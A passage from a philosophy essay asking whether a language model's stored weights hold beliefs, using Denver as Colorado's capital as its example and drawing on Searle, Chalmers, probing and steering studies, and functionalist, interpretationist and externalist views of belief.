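- *Coherence*: a model that represents "Denver is the capital" as true should represent "Denver is not the capital" as false, and rewording a statement shouldn't change the result.
- *Uniformity*: the model should mark truth in the same way whether the subject is cities, numbers or plants.
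- *Use*: the model should rely on the state when it produces its output.

No single condition is enough. Accuracy isn't, because the probe that failed on penguins had been accurate on its original data, and coherence isn't, because what most Westerners believe might be fairly coherent. Herrmann and Levinstein also mention some weak evidence against uniformity. Researchers have found that a model may represent truth differently in positive and negated statements about the same cities.

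A person can arguably have beliefs without meeting all these conditions. A woman whose parents lied to her about everything has many beliefs, though few accurate ones. And if neuroscientists found that our brains store facts about places and numbers in completely different ways, we would still count both as beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein more or less accept this. They say that a model which tracked truth in different ways for different subjects would still have beliefs in some sense, and that they want uniformity because it lets us extend a probe to new subjects. So their conditions are for deciding when it is useful to call something a belief, whereas Searle wanted to know what makes it true that someone has one.

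The conditions also concern states that occur while a model is running. To apply them to the disk in the drawer, we would have to say that its weights *would* produce a suitable state if someone loaded them, which is another claim about a capacity.

Chalmers wants researchers to build a system for *thought logging*, which would list a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they change. A log of a chess program might record its goal of winning, its judgement that a certain queen move would win, and then its goal of making that move. He argues that knowing which concepts are active isn't enough. If a model's activations involve *kill* and *humans*, it matters a great deal whether they represent "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and whether this is a goal or only a prediction.

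A complete log of a model's attitudes would be impossible, because anyone who believes that Denver is the capital arguably also believes that Denver is the capital or pigs can fly, and so on without end. Chalmers suggests that a log might include only attitudes that are active at the time, but then the log would be blank for a model that isn't running, as it would be for the sleeper. He also suggests letting people query the log for attitudes of a certain kind, which would suit standing beliefs better. But we would still need to know which answers reflect beliefs the model already had and which it worked out in response to the query, as with the sleeper and his kitchen.

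Existing methods are far from what Chalmers wants. Probes usually test one statement at a time, and researchers must already know whether it is true. Probes work best in small artificial worlds. For example, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and found that probes could read the pieces' positions from its activations. When researchers changed the activations so that one square seemed to hold a white piece instead of a black one, the network made moves that suited the altered board.

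### What a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something like Block's access consciousness in models made by Anthropic. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they worked out which pattern of activations would make the model more likely to output that word, immediately or later. They averaged the result over a thousand texts to find out what the model was ready to output if the occasion arose, not only what it was about to output.

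In one test, researchers gave a model the words "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and it output "8". The pattern for "spider" appeared in its activations, though the word was in neither the prompt nor the answer. When they replaced this pattern with the one for "ant", the model output "6". In another test, they replaced the pattern for "France" with the one for "China", and the model gave the capital, language and continent of China. They tried 192 such replacements with countries, months, animals and numbers. The model gave the answer that matched the replacement in 76 cases, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the change.

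Other tasks didn't depend on these patterns. The researchers gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When they asked it for a famous author in the language of the passage, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. So some information about the language guides the model's writing without passing through the patterns it uses for reports. Block's speakers, who pronounce "singer" correctly but can't state the rule, may be similar.

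The evidence about facts like the capital of Colorado is mixed. Gurnee and colleagues count simple recall among the tasks that a model can do automatically. But when they suppressed the model's most active patterns, it did much worse on trivia questions, and when they replaced its pattern for France with the one for China, it named a different capital. Perhaps a model sometimes outputs "Denver" automatically, as a person finishes a proverb, and sometimes does so using an internal state that it could also report.

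The study also bears on whether the assistant is just another character. In one example, a user writes that he has taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that his pain is gone. While a model trained as an assistant was still processing this sentence, patterns for "unsafe" and "dangerous" appeared. Before that training, the same model showed patterns for words like "pain" and "now" at this point. When the trained model played other characters, patterns for "fictional" and "disclaimer" often appeared. The assistant therefore seems to be built into the weights more deeply than Darwin, and the comparison with Hamlet fits the assistant less well.

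None of this establishes whether the model has subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues say that access is a purely functional notion, and they take no position on experience. When they suppressed some of the patterns, the model described its own "stream of consciousness" in flat, mechanical language. We can't infer that the suppression took away an experience of the model's own, because the model also wrote this way when they asked it to describe how someone feels on opening a letter from a person they haven't heard from in years. The suppression seems to have affected how the model writes about anybody's experience.

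### What would change each verdict

Searle would deny that the disk believes anything, or that the computer does while it is running the model. On his view, a computer that outputs "Denver" only behaves as if it had a belief about Colorado. Chalmers is willing to say that even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a goal, as long as we don't take this to imply that it has a mind. Searle could accept this way of talking, but only as a description of as-if intentionality.

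He would have to reconsider if running the model caused conscious thoughts about Denver. An idle computer with the weights loaded would then be much like the sleeper, since it would contain something that could cause the right conscious thought. The same is less clear of the disk in the drawer, which can't cause anything until someone connects it to a machine. Probes and causal tests won't show whether running the model causes such thoughts.

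A functionalist does not need evidence of consciousness before attributing beliefs to a model. She wants to know whether the weights give the running model a state that plays the role of a belief. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue that language models satisfy key conditions of several theories of representation, including those based on information, causes and biological function. If they are right, she could say that a disk in a drawer has a belief in roughly the way a sleeping person does, though she may prefer to say so only once the model has been loaded onto a computer.

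Her verdict depends on whether the same state has all the effects we expect the belief to have. Suppose the engineer edits the weights so that the model completes "The capital of Colorado is" with "Boulder". If a user then asks where to protest against the state legislature, a model with a single belief about the capital should send him to Boulder. If it still sends him to Denver, the engineer has found only a habit of completing one sentence, and the functionalist should look for the belief in some other state of the model.

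Interpretationists pay less attention to the weights, because they think a system has beliefs if these make the best sense of its behaviour as a whole. Most of them would not require consciousness or any particular internal state. The choice between the three candidates therefore matters. All the text that computers have ever produced using one set of weights would include Aristotle, Darwin and the assistant contradicting each other. A single conversation, or the assistant across many conversations, is a much better subject for interpretation. An interpretationist can excuse a model's silence when it isn't running, just as we excuse Joe's silence about the beer when he has blacked out.

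Unstable answers could change her mind. Chalmers notes that models give consistent answers on many subjects, but that on others the answer depends on how the user phrases the question. If the assistant output "Denver" when a user asked for the capital and "Boulder" when a user asked where the governor works, neither the belief that the capital is Denver nor the belief that it is Boulder would make good sense of its behaviour. Its answers about the capital of Colorado are probably stable, but the only way to find out is to ask in many different ways.

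An externalist would ask how the word "Denver" got into the model. Its training text came largely from people who had lived in the city, visited it or read about it, so there is a causal chain from Denver to the weights. Most of us acquired our beliefs about Denver in a similar way, without going there. Chalmers thinks language models arguably inherit the meanings of the words they use. If so, two disks with exactly the same numbers could differ in content. A disk from Twin Earth, trained on text about Twin Earth's Denver, would hold a record about that city instead of ours.

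Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject this sort of view in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have literal meaning only if whoever produces them has the right kind of intentions, and that language models can't plausibly have these. They also discuss the reply that a model can defer to the people whose words it uses. A schoolboy who hears of Denver for the first time can mean the city by deferring to his teacher, but he presumably intends to use the name as she does. An externalist needs to show either that a model can have such an intention or that training on other people's sentences can take its place. But even if the model's outputs are meaningless, its activations might represent Denver, as an animal can represent its burrow without a word for it.

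The externalist cares most about how the numbers got onto the disk, which no examination of the disk could reveal. If a power surge scrambled a blank disk and happened to leave on it exactly the numbers in the engineer's model, any computer would run the two files identically, and every probe would give the same scores. But no text about Colorado helped produce the scrambled disk, so the externalist should say of it what Millikan says of Swampman, that nothing in it is about Denver.
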